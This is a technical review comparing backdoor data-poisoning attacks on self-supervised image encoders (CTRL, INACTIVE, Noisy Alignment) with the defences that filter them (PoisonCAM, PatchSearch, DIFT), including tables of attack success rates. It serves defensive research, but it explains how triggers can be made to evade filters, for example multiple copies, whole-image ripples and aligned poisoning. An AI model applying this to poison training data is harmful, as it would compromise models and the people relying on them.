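Qian and colleagues describe their central assumption in two ways. One is that hiding the trigger moves a picture from the target category to its true category. This fits a cat picture with the trigger pasted on to fool a classifier. It doesn't fit the poisoned training images in Saha and colleagues' attack, which PoisonCAM has to find. Those images already show the target category, so a poisoned Rottweiler picture still shows a Rottweiler when the trigger is hidden.

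In the other version, the picture moves from a cluster of triggered pictures to its true cluster. This can happen in the training data only if the encoder separates Rottweilers with the square from Rottweilers without it. Using 1,000 clusters leaves room for that, since ImageNet-100 has 100 categories and each could fill about ten. With only 100 clusters, poisoned and clean Rottweilers would be more likely to share a cluster.

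If poisoned and clean pictures share a cluster, hiding the trigger doesn't change which cluster a picture belongs to, so PoisonCAM can score a mask only by how it changes the picture's distance from the cluster's centre. If most of the cluster is poisoned, its centre reflects the trigger, so hiding the trigger moves the picture away from the centre and the mask correctly gets a high score. But if most of the cluster is clean, the trigger is what makes the picture unusual. Hiding it moves the picture closer to the centre, so masks over the trigger get low scores and PoisonCAM is likely to choose another part of the picture, such as a dog's face.

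At a 1% poison rate, every picture of the target category carries the trigger, so there may be no cluster of clean Rottweilers for a masked picture to move to. It could move to the cluster of a similar breed or stay where it is. PoisonCAM still found nearly all the poisoned pictures at this rate, so either the masked pictures do move or the distances are informative enough even if they don't.

The high catch rate supports the assumption only indirectly. Qian and colleagues measured it on the highest-ranked windows, and a window can hardly rank that high unless it contains most of a trigger. Poisoned pictures for which the masking failed would get low poison scores and be left out of the sample. The published attention maps show bright spots on the triggers, but they cover only a few pictures. Researchers could test the assumption more directly by hiding exactly the trigger in all 650 poisoned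 pictures, since they know where it is, and counting how many change cluster.

The defence can succeed even if masking doesn't work on every poisoned picture. The search only has to find a small set of windows that contain the trigger, because the poison classifier then looks for the remaining poisoned pictures. If masking failed on half the poisoned pictures, the other half could still provide enough windows, as long as the search sampled some of those pictures.

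### Triggers that are harder to hide

An attacker could paste several copies of the trigger on each picture. If there are five, a single mask will usually leave at least four mostly visible, so the picture will probably stay in its cluster. The distances may still reveal one copy, which is enough for the paste test. But hiding one copy might move the vector less than hiding the dog's face, in which case PoisonCAM would select the face. PatchSearch performed well with five triggers in Tejankar and colleagues' tests. Qian and colleagues tried attacks with two or three different triggers, but each trigger had its own target category, which is a different problem from having several triggers in one picture.

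A trigger much larger than the window is also hard to hide. A 60-pixel mask can cover at most 36% of a 100-pixel trigger, and the encoder may recognise the rest. A much smaller trigger, such as one of 20 pixels, is easy to hide, but almost 90% of the candidate window would then be ordinary background, which the paste test would paste along with the trigger.

Qian and colleagues found in their own data that oversized triggers were hard for the search to find, and that the poison classifier missed some pictures whose triggers were unusually large or small. The attacker had pasted triggers of one fixed size, so the differences probably arose because the photographs vary in size before the program scales them for the encoder.

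A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size could probably choose the window size from the spread of the poison scores, as with PatchSearch, but would have to repeat both the masking and the pasting for each size.

Masking is unlikely to work against a trigger spread over the whole image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) describes an attack that alters the entire image, which makes Grad-CAM ineffective. A 60-pixel mask would leave about 93% of such a trigger in place.

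## What cluster activation masking achieved, and a disputed comparison

Qian and colleagues tested PoisonCAM against Saha and colleagues' attack. They trained ViT-B encoders with MoCo-v3 and attacked the usual ten targets in ImageNet-100. They also attacked three categories of STL-10, using 5,000 training images and poisoning half of the target category, for a poison rate of 5%.

For comparison, they ran PatchSearch on the same backdoored encoders, using its published code. After each defence had filtered the training set, they trained a new encoder on the remaining pictures and tested it with a linear probe. The table gives the averages in percent:

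| Dataset, poison rate | Defence | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | None | 69.3 | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| | PatchSearch (re-run) | 66.9 | 58.5 | 4.8 |
| | PoisonCAM | 69.7 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-100, 1% | None | 69.2 | 37.0 | 50.4 |
| | PatchSearch (re-run) | 67.4 | 60.6 | 2.0 |
| | PoisonCAM | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1.1 |
| STL-10, 5% | None | 63.7 | 45.3 | 31.7 |
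| | PatchSearch (re-run) | 62.8 | 46.4 | 5.1 |
| | PoisonCAM | 64.0 | 51.9 | 4.1 |

On ImageNet-100, PoisonCAM removed nearly all of the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. Its ASR of 0.7% is close to the 0.5% that Tejankar and colleagues measured for encoders trained on clean data. At the 1% poison rate, the ASR was 1.1% with the trigger and 0.7% without it, so the trigger had little remaining effect.

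These tests all used ViT-B, an encoder that is easy to backdoor. PatchSearch had struggled most with a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, where the backdoor was weaker. A better way of finding triggers would be most useful there, but the ViT-B results don't show whether masking would help.

### Accuracy on STL-10

On STL-10, PoisonCAM reduced the ASR to 4.1%. Without the trigger, the probe still assigned 3.3% of pictures from other categories to the target category, so most of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with the backdoor.

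Patched accuracy was still 12 points below clean accuracy, about twice the gap on ImageNet-100. The gap was widest for the attack whose target class was car. Filtering with PoisonCAM cut that attack's ASR from 41.3% to 3.1%, but patched accuracy rose only from 41.2% to 43.6%, because the classifier now rarely labeled patched images as cars but mostly gave them other wrong labels instead.

The square may hide too much of the picture. STL-10's pictures are 96 pixels wide, so a 50-pixel square pasted at that scale would cover 27% of one. On small pictures, a trigger can greatly reduce accuracy even when the encoder has no backdoor. In a CIFAR10 test by Tejankar and colleagues, an 8-pixel trigger on 32-pixel pictures lowered a clean encoder's accuracy from 79.2% to 54.3%. Qian and colleagues' comparison has no clean encoder for STL-10, so it's unclear how much of the 12-point gap is due to the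 backdoor.

### Several targets, and shorter training

Qian and colleagues also planted several backdoors at once. They poisoned images of Rottweilers and tabby cats with a different trigger for each, then added ambulances with a third. PoisonCAM's top 5 and top 500 candidate windows both contained more of the real triggers than PatchSearch's did. Both methods did worse further down the ranking.

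This experiment tested only the search, not the complete defence. One trigger could fill most of the top 20, leaving the poison classifier with few examples of the others. High coverage of the triggers therefore doesn't guarantee that filtering would remove every backdoor.

Like Tejankar and colleagues, they checked how soon an encoder learns the backdoor. With the laptop as the target, the attack produced 2,390 false positives after 60 of the 200 rounds, close to the final 2,593. With the goose as the target, it produced 566 after 60 rounds, 1,223 after 100 and 1,758 at the end. The right time to stop training the search encoder again depended on the target.

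### The headline figure

According to the paper's abstract, PoisonCAM detects triggers with 96% accuracy, compared with 3% for PatchSearch. These figures are the share of the 100 highest-ranked windows that contained the trigger, for one target, Rottweiler, at a poison rate of 0.5%. In the top 20, the shares were 95% and 10%, so PatchSearch found two windows with the trigger in its top 20 and only one more in the next 80.

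By contrast, Tejankar and colleagues had reported that all of PatchSearch's top 20 pictures were poisoned for the same target and poison rate. Their averages over the ten targets were 96.5% for the top 20 and 73.5% for the top 100.

Tejankar and colleagues count poisoned pictures, while Qian and colleagues count windows that contain the trigger. Only the first group would count a poisoned picture as a success if its window missed the trigger. But such a window should rarely score high enough to reach the top 20, so the counting method is unlikely to explain the gap between 100% and 10%.

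The 3% figure also makes PatchSearch look much less effective than it was. In Qian and colleagues' re-run, PatchSearch still reduced the ASR for Rottweiler from 63.9% to 0.4%, while PoisonCAM reduced it to 0.5%.

### How a poor search can still remove the backdoor

PatchSearch's poison classifier can work even if only two of its 20 training windows contain the real trigger. PatchSearch makes each poisonous example by pasting in a window chosen at random, so about a tenth of these examples contain the trigger. With Tejankar and colleagues' settings, the classifier processes up to 64,000 pictures in training. If half of them have a pasted window, about 3,200 show the trigger. The trigger looks almost the same every time, so the classifier can learn to recognise it.

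The other 18 windows contain ordinary details, and the classifier learns to flag those too. For Rottweiler, the re-run removed 8,449 pictures, including 97.1% of the poisoned ones, but roughly 7,800 of the removed pictures were clean.

The rule for stopping training may make this worse, because it relies on a test set in which the 20 highest-scoring pictures count as poisonous. If most of those are clean, a classifier can do better on the test by flagging clean pictures.

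In the re-run at a 0.5% poison rate, PatchSearch deleted a tenth of the training set on average, and clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with no defence. It did the most damage with the goose at a 1% poison rate, where it deleted 34,793 pictures, more than a quarter of the set, and clean accuracy fell from 69.7% to 61.9%.

The individual results at the 0.5% rate also show where PatchSearch failed to remove the backdoor:

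| Target | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, PatchSearch re-run (%) | ASR, PoisonCAM (%) | Recall, PatchSearch re-run (%) | Removed, PatchSearch re-run | Removed, PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 63.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 97.1 | 8,449 | 1,556 |
| Tabby cat | 61.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.2 | 11,341 | 2,314 |
| Ambulance | 9.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 31.5 | 13,212 | 3,509 |
| Pickup truck | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 96.8 | 16,523 | 921 |
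| Laptop | 52.4 | 24.5 | 2.4 | 68.5 | 14,944 | 1,245 |
| Goose | 35.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 14,002 | 844 |
| Pirate ship | 22.2 | 15.1 | 0.2 | 53.5 | 18,421 | 1,924 |
| Gas mask | 58.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.7 | 4,785 | 1,457 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 32.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.9 | 6,600 | 806 |
| American lobster | 42.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 19,798 | 1,132 |

Nearly all of the difference in average ASR comes from the ambulance, the laptop and the pirate ship. For the other seven targets, the average ASR was 0.7% with either defence, but PoisonCAM deleted far fewer clean pictures.

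In the laptop case, PatchSearch left about 205 of the 650 poisoned pictures in the training set. These made up less than 0.2% of the remaining pictures, yet the encoder trained on that set still had an ASR of 24.5%. For at least some targets, a filter for this encoder evidently has to catch well over two thirds of the poisoned pictures.

### Two sets of results for PatchSearch

The next table compares the re-run with the results that Tejankar and colleagues published for ViT-B and MoCo-v3. All figures are averages over the ten targets.

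| Poison rate | Defence | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Images removed | ASR afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, original | 98.8 | 48.3 | 1,567 | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, re-run | 84.4 | 5.4 | 12,808 | 4.8 |
| 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 98.7 | 49.3 | 1,571 | 0.7 |
| 1% | PatchSearch, original | 99.0 | 59.5 | 2,368 | 1.5 |
| 1% | PatchSearch, re-run | 99.0 | 20.9 | 10,741 | 2.0 |
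| 1% | PoisonCAM | 99.1 | 64.3 | 2,215 | 1.1 |

PoisonCAM almost exactly matches the original PatchSearch results at the 0.5% rate and is slightly more precise at 1%. So replacing Grad-CAM with masking makes little difference to the finished defence if those original results are typical, but it makes the defence much more reliable and saves thousands of clean pictures if the re-run is typical.

The precision figures are averages that give every target equal weight, regardless of how many pictures the filter removed for it. PoisonCAM's precision at the 0.5% rate ranged from 18.2% for the ambulance to 79.0% for the vacuum cleaner. If one pools all the removed pictures instead, about 40% were poisoned for PoisonCAM and for the original PatchSearch, and about 4% for the re-run, a gap just as wide as in the averages.

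Qian and colleagues' figures for the 1% rate also contain small errors. They report an average of 11,175 pictures removed by PatchSearch in their detailed results but 10,741 in their summary. They list 7,918 removed pictures for both the pickup truck and the laptop. At the precision they report, the laptop figure would include more than 1,700 poisoned pictures, but the category has only about 1,300 pictures. These errors are far too small to explain the disagreement, and the averages for the 0.5% rate match the individual results.

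### Possible causes

One possible cause is the encoders, because Tejankar and colleagues hadn't released theirs and Qian and colleagues had to train new ones with the same architecture and method. Weaker backdoors in the new encoders would have made the triggers harder for PatchSearch to find, but the average ASR before any defence was higher in the re-run, at 38.8% compared with 34.5%. For Rottweiler, it was 63.9% in the re-run and 28.5% in Tejankar and colleagues' results, yet the share of real triggers in the top 20 fell from 100% to 10%.

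A weak backdoor could still have mattered for the ambulance, whose ASR was 9.6% in the re-run and 15.1% originally. The laptop and the pirate ship had slightly stronger backdoors in the re-run than originally, so weak backdoors don't explain their low recall.

Even if the encoders react equally strongly to a trigger, they might produce different heatmaps or sort the poisoned pictures into different clusters. Tejankar and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times, but this only measures how much the linear probe varies, not how much the search would vary between encoders trained on the same poisoned data.

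The Grad-CAM setup is another possible explanation. A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so applying Grad-CAM to the ViT-B requires choosing a layer and arranging its outputs in a grid. A poor choice could produce the scattered heatmaps that Qian and colleagues observed. They used the published PatchSearch code, which should have determined these choices, but a different version of the Grad-CAM software could still have changed the result.

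PatchSearch sometimes worked well when Qian and colleagues ran it, so a fault that ruined every run seems unlikely. On STL-10, its precision was 80.7% for the bird and 92.7% for the deer, with recall above 96% for both. For the vacuum cleaner at a 1% poison rate on ImageNet-100, it removed 2,023 pictures with a precision of 63.5%, slightly better than the original average. For the tabby cat at that rate, it was more precise than PoisonCAM (34.1% compared with 25.3%). A setting that works for some encoders and fails for others would fit these results better.

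The three failing targets (the ambulance, the laptop and the pirate ship) explain the low average recall but not the low precision. Without them, average recall in the re-run at 0.5% would be 98.6%, almost the same as originally reported, but precision would still be only about 7%. No target's precision exceeded 13.5%.

Tuning may have given PoisonCAM an advantage. Qian and colleagues chose its masks and window size by comparing results on Rottweiler, where they knew the position of every trigger. For settings that the two methods share, such as the number of clusters and the number of pictures sampled from each, they used PatchSearch's defaults. Sampling more pictures might have helped PatchSearch with the difficult targets, as it had for the ambulance in Tejankar and colleagues' tests. But the same defaults had worked well originally, so a lack of tuning can't be the whole explanation.

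### A test that could settle it

The most direct test would be to run the public PatchSearch code on the encoder and poisoned pictures from Qian and colleagues' Rottweiler experiment. Qian and colleagues promise to release their code, poisoned datasets and trained models once their paper is accepted. If PatchSearch finds the trigger easily, the problem lay in how they ran it. If it fails again, something about the encoder or the data makes the trigger hard for Grad-CAM to find. Training several more encoders on the same pictures, each from a different random start, would show how often the trigger is hard to find.

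A second test could compare Grad-CAM and masking without the rest of the two defences. A researcher would have each method choose a window in each of the 650 poisoned pictures, then count how many of each method's windows contain the trigger. Repeating this with different Grad-CAM layers would show how much the choice of layer matters. Running the same test on the laptop, pirate ship and ambulance encoders would help explain the low recall. Testing the Rottweiler encoder can't do this because recall there was already 97.1%.

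## Triggers that are not patches, and whether poisoned images still cluster

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM work only if the trigger fits in a small region of the image and the poisoned images lie close enough together in representation space for clustering to gather some of them. An attacker can break the first requirement by spreading the trigger over the whole image. Researchers have reached different conclusions about where poisoned images lie in representation space, so it is less clear how often attacks break the second.

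### A ripple across the whole picture

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CTRL, a poisoning attack whose trigger is a faint ripple. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across it to fine ones that change every few pixels. CTRL strengthens a few of these patterns. It changes only the colour channels, not brightness, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. The ripple repeats across the picture, so every part contains some of it.

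As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of the target category and has no control over training. A random crop can miss a patch or cut it in half, but every crop contains some of the ripple. When Li and colleagues always put the patch in the lower right corner, where many crops miss it, the patch attack did no better than guessing.

They poisoned 1% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 categories) and ImageNet-100, whose pictures they shrank to 64×64 pixels. The encoders were ResNet-18s trained with SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam, which is another view-matching method without negatives. The table gives the attack success rates in percent:

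| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| | CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| | CTRL | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 10.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| | CTRL | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of at least 99%, which applies to CIFAR-10 when the trigger is five times as strong on the test pictures as on the poisoned ones. The results in the table use a test trigger twice as strong. With equal strengths, Li and colleagues report 36% in one experiment and 67% in another. An attacker could realistically use a stronger trigger at test time, because only the poisoned pictures have to get through data collection unnoticed. The success rate also falls with the poison rate. On CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, it was 69% at a poison rate of 1%, 59% at 0.5% and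 12% at 0.1%.

Li and colleagues tried several defences. Activation clustering failed to pick out the target category even when they supplied the labels it needs. SCAn, which checks whether the pictures in a class look like a mixture of two groups, found 28% of the triggered pictures, compared with 97% for a patch trigger in a supervised classifier. Neural Cleanse gave an average anomaly score of 0.72, below its detection threshold of 2. They ruled out MNTD because it would require training thousands of extra models. Fine-tuning the whole network instead of training only a classifier lowered the ASR from 86% to 72%.

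Adding random noise to the training images worked better. Moderate noise left the ASR high, but stronger noise, at about a tenth of the brightness range, cut it to 16% and lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. Li and colleagues object that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much noise is enough. The objection is fair, but a defender willing to lose a couple of points of accuracy could add a lot of noise anyway.

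### Blurring and the ripple

Li and colleagues describe their trigger as resistant to the changes that training makes to each view. Their training program cropped, flipped and recoloured the pictures but didn't blur them. Many programs do blur pictures, which weakens fine ripples by averaging neighbouring pixels.

Chen, Gui and colleagues, in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), ran CTRL with and without blurring. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT* (2026), also ran it, apparently with the stronger trigger on the poisoned pictures as well as the test pictures. The ranges below cover the training methods that each group used:

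| Test of CTRL | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 61.9–85.3 | 20.4–39.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 97.8–99.0 | 49.1–67.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, with blurring | 11.2–22.0 | 0.1–4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, without blurring | 40.1–81.1 | Not given |

On CIFAR-10, blurring causes most of the attack's loss of effectiveness, since Chen and colleagues changed nothing else between their two runs. On ImageNet-100, they also used a lower poison rate (0.5%) and probably larger images, so blurring may not be the only reason for the attack's failure. An attacker could respond with a coarser or stronger ripple, which Li and colleagues note makes the attack more effective but easier to notice.

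### An invisible trigger in a finished encoder

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* introduces an attack called INACTIVE. Hanrong Zhang, Zhenting Wang and colleagues first tried invisible triggers from supervised learning, such as a slight warping of the picture, but these mostly failed on self-supervised encoders. View matching trains an encoder to ignore small changes in colour and shape, so it also ignores triggers that resemble them. INACTIVE therefore trains a separate network to add a subtle change to the whole picture. The network learns to make triggered pictures differ in colour and brightness from the views used in training, while keeping them close to the originals.

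INACTIVE alters an already trained encoder, as *BadEncoder* does, so there is no poison rate and no poisoned pretraining data for PatchSearch or PoisonCAM to filter. Its ASR averaged 99.1% with encoders trained on CIFAR10 or STL10 and classifiers for objects, traffic signs or house numbers, and 98.7% with Google's ImageNet encoder. Average accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

The attack also got past every defence Zhang and colleagues tried. DECREE classified all six encoders as clean. Beatrix, which detects abnormal representations, flagged 499 of 500 triggered pictures for *BadEncoder* on CIFAR10 and none of 500 for INACTIVE. On STL10 it flagged 458 for *BadEncoder* and 5 for INACTIVE.

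ASSET, the closest of these defences to a training-data filter, tries to make a network react differently to poisoned and clean pictures. It found 7% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues give the poison rate in this test as 100%, which presumably refers to a single category, since there were clean pictures left to flag. They also report that the attack withstood STRIP, Neural Cleanse, Grad-CAM, JPEG compression, two kinds of noise and a defence they designed for it.

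These results provide little evidence about poisoning, because INACTIVE trains the trigger and the encoder together, each adapting to the other. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset can't do that, and the same trigger might be much weaker.

### Why blanking a window doesn't help

A PoisonCAM mask hides only about 7% of a trigger that covers the whole picture, such as a ripple. In Chen and colleagues' settings for MoCo v2, training crops can contain as little as 20% of a picture. An encoder that has learned the ripple from such crops should easily recognise it in the 93% left unmasked.

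A ripple trigger is spread across the picture, so all 256 masked copies of a poisoned picture should keep it and differ in what else the masks hide. PoisonCAM would then choose the region that matters most for other reasons, such as a dog's face. Grad-CAM has a similar problem, because the ripple's influence isn't concentrated in any one window.

A window cut from a CTRL picture contains part of the ripple, so pasting it on other pictures might still move some of them to another cluster. But the ripple would cover only 7% of each picture, and neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether that is enough. A larger window would include more of the trigger, but harmless windows of that size would also score higher.

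A defender could adapt masking to CTRL by removing one frequency band at a time, instead of one window, and checking whether the image changes cluster. But the defender would have to guess what kind of trigger the attacker used, and the method might do nothing against INACTIVE, whose trigger isn't confined to a few frequencies.

### Poisoned pictures among clean ones

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared backdoors in supervised classifiers with backdoors in encoders trained by view matching, which they call contrastive learning. They trained ResNet-18s with 1% of the data poisoned, using the same datasets and kinds of trigger for both.

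In the supervised classifiers, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, sometimes to zero within a few rounds of training, because the trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of an object such as a truck. In the contrastive encoders, the two losses fell at about the same pace.

The representations differed as well. In plots of the supervised classifier, the poisoned pictures formed their own group, well away from the clean pictures with the same label. In the contrastive encoder, they overlapped with the clean pictures of the target category. To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues took a set *T* of clean target pictures, found the *k* nearest neighbours of each among pictures from every category plus a group of poisoned ones, and counted how many neighbours came from each group *c*:

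$$\text{entanglement}(c) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \frac{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ in group } c}{k}$$

For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned and a similar share were clean pictures of the target category. In the supervised classifiers, poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbours than pictures from an unrelated category.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of labels. A supervised classifier can learn to link the trigger to "truck" from the labels alone, without placing the poisoned pictures anywhere near real trucks in its feature space. Without labels, only the truck in the poisoned picture can link the trigger to trucks, so the encoder must represent both.

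In their paper on CTRL, Li and colleagues had derived how strong the trigger should be for this to work. They assume that the vector of a triggered picture is a mixture, with a share α from the trigger and 1 − α from the rest of the picture. The average similarity between a triggered picture of something else and a clean picture of the target is then at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

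where ε is a small number that reflects how imperfectly the encoder matches views. With ε = 0.1, for example, this bound is 0.40 at α = 0.5, rises to about 0.55 near α = 0.78 and is back at 0.40 at α = 0.9. A weak trigger has too little influence, and a very strong one drowns out the target.

The experiment is better evidence than the lower bound, which can fall even when the similarity does not. As Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger on CIFAR-10, both the overlap and the attack success rate rose to about 100% and then dropped towards zero. The success rate of the supervised attack rose and stayed high. An attacker who wants a strong backdoor in a self-supervised encoder therefore has a reason to leave the poisoned pictures looking like the target category, which also makes them harder to separate.

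### Supervised filters on self-supervised encoders

Several supervised defences assume that poisoned pictures are learned unusually fast or lie apart from the others. Li and colleagues tested some of them on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the pictures whose loss falls fastest. SCAn received clean pictures to calibrate it. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures that each method found, in percent:

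| Defence | Trigger | Setting | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Ripple | Isolates 1% of the data | 92.8 | 2.4 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Ripple | Isolates 20% of the data | 99.8 | 63.6 |
| SCAn | Ripple | 2% false alarms | 68.0 | 28.0 |
| SCAn | Patch | 2% false alarms | 85.5 | 76.7 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning's failure is consistent with the encoder learning poisoned and clean pictures at similar speeds. With a patch trigger and a 2% false-alarm rate, SCAn detected almost as large a share of the poisoned pictures in the contrastive encoder as in the supervised classifier. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the share detected in the contrastive encoder fell to 28.4%. Patch-poisoned pictures were therefore partly separable even without labels in training, and much of SCAn's difficulty came from the ripple trigger.

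Neural Cleanse missed both triggers in the contrastive setting. It also missed the ripple in the supervised classifier, where its score of 1.47 was below the threshold. Activation clustering again failed to identify the target category. STRIP caught about as many poisoned images as random guessing would, and pruning the encoder's neurons lowered accuracy about as fast as it removed the backdoor.

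PatchSearch and PoisonCAM need only a few poisoned pictures to stand out in the paste test, so the poisoned pictures don't have to form one neat group. But the overlap could hurt PoisonCAM, whose masks work best when a poisoned picture sits in a cluster of mostly poisoned pictures. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, only about a tenth of the target category carried the trigger, compared with half in the usual ImageNet-100 attack. Clean pictures would therefore probably outnumber poisoned ones in many of the target's clusters.

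### Looking for dense groups

Poisoned images can lie among clean ones in the embedding space and still be unusually close to each other. K-means is poorly suited to finding such a group because it assigns every image to the nearest cluster center, regardless of how densely the images are packed.

Density-based clustering builds clusters from regions where pictures are close together. DBSCAN, the best-known method, takes a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A picture with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, as do any other pictures within the radius of a core point in that cluster. DBSCAN treats the remaining pictures as noise. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters, and a cluster can have any shape.

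Suppose that 4,500 clean truck pictures lie about 0.5 apart, and 500 poisoned ones among them lie only 0.1 apart. K-means with a single centre for trucks would put all 5,000 in one cluster. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.15 would return the 500 poisoned pictures as a cluster and most of the clean ones as noise. With a radius of 0.6 it would merge everything, and with 0.05 it would find nothing, so the choice of radius is critical. OPTICS, a related method, does not rely on a single radius. It orders the pictures so that dense groups appear as runs of short distances, and the user can then pick out groups of different densities.

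Li and colleagues' overlap measure can't rule out such a group, because it is based on the neighbours of clean pictures and doesn't show how close the poisoned pictures are to each other. Li and colleagues themselves proposed density-based filtering as one of the more promising alternatives to the supervised defences. Zhu and colleagues, who describe that proposal as using DBSCAN and OPTICS, say such filters either miss too many poisoned pictures or take much longer to run.

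Zhu and colleagues measured what was left of CTRL after DBSCAN had filtered the data and they had retrained the encoder. They compared this with their own method, DIFT. All figures are ASRs in percent, at a poison rate of 1%:

| Dataset | Training method | No defence | DBSCAN and retraining | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0 | 47.4 | 2.0 |
| | MoCo | 97.8 | 51.9 | 2.5 |
| | BYOL | 98.4 | 52.4 | 1.5 |
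| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2 | 74.7 | 0.7 |
| | MoCo | 95.9 | 65.6 | 0.0 |
| | BYOL | 96.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| | MoCo | 67.1 | 48.8 | 5.2 |
| | BYOL | 53.8 | 41.6 | 3.6 |

DBSCAN evidently found some of the poisoned images but left enough for the backdoor to keep working. Adding pruning reduced the ASR further, to between 13% and 35%.

DIFT also looks for dense groups, but it does so during training. After each round, it measures the distance from every picture to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and takes the pictures with the shortest distances as candidates. Some of these are clean pictures that happen to lie close together, so DIFT compares each candidate with ten trusted pictures from every category. It removes candidates that are near the trusted pictures of any category, because a poisoned picture should be far from all of them. DIFT keeps only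 the pictures that it flags repeatedly, then labels others with similar representations as poisoned too.

DIFT then trains the encoder to push the flagged pictures apart and finishes the training without them. Both steps seem necessary. Without the first, the ASR for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points on the two CIFAR datasets and by 3 to 4 points on ImageNet-100.

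The check against trusted pictures works only if the poisoned pictures lie far from every category, including the target. Zhu and colleagues' plot for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 shows them far from every category, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that they mix with the target. The stronger trigger used in the plot may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues saw the overlap shrink when the trigger became too strong. The attack still worked because a classifier can assign a distant group to the target category if it falls inside the target's region.

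Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned pictures must cluster. Their bound on the distance between two representations contains the term 1/γ², where γ is the poison rate. At 1%, the rate used in all their experiments, this term is 10,000, so the bound allows almost any distance. The real evidence for clustering therefore comes from the experiments. Unlike PatchSearch and PoisonCAM, the method also needs trusted pictures sorted by category.

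### Noisy Alignment

The ripple trigger gets past patch filters because it isn't confined to one part of the image. Chen and colleagues' Noisy Alignment attack also gets past PatchSearch, even though it uses the same coloured squares as Saha and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues criticise earlier poisoning attacks for relying only on the trigger and target appearing in the same picture, which they consider a fragile link. They argue that such an attack trains the encoder to respond to the trigger but not to disregard everything else. If someone pastes the trigger on a picture of a panda, the encoder still responds to the panda, and that response may outweigh its response to the trigger.

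They split the vector *v* of a triggered picture into a part that points towards the target's vector *u* and a part *v*⊥ at right angles to it. If α now stands for the length of the part along *u*, the similarity to the target is

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

The attacker can raise this by increasing α or by shrinking *v*⊥, which represents the panda. *BadEncoder* does both, because it trains the encoder directly. *Noisy Alignment* imitates this using only poisoned data. It combines a target picture with an unrelated, triggered picture, so that training sometimes matches a view of one with a view of the other. The encoder learns to discard the unrelated content when the trigger is present.

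At a poison rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was 84.8% for MoCo v2, 71.4% for BYOL, 97.1% for SimSiam and 64.8% for SimCLR. Chen and colleagues report gains of 1.2 to 45.9 points over the best earlier attack. The 1.2-point figure excludes the BLTO attack, which reached 77.6% with BYOL. Chen and colleagues discount that result because BLTO's trigger resembles the target so closely that it also fools many clean encoders.

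Their baseline, Saha and colleagues' attack, is also surprisingly strong. It reached 50.9% with MoCo v2 in these tests, compared with 9.3% in the original paper and roughly chance level in Dai and colleagues' replication. The stated poison rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 doesn't match the 2,500 poisoned images, which would be 5% of the dataset's 50,000 training images.

An appendix to *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* gives the results for PatchSearch:

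| Training method | ASR before filtering (%) | ASR after filtering (%) | Pictures removed | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.8 | 61.0 | 38,710 | 46.3 | 0.8 |
| SimSiam | 97.1 | 77.1 | 28,666 | 49.1 | 1.2 |

For MoCo v2, PatchSearch deleted about 30% of the training set and caught 46% of the poisoned images, while deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 30%. PatchSearch's result here is far worse than even the disappointing re-run by Qian and colleagues.

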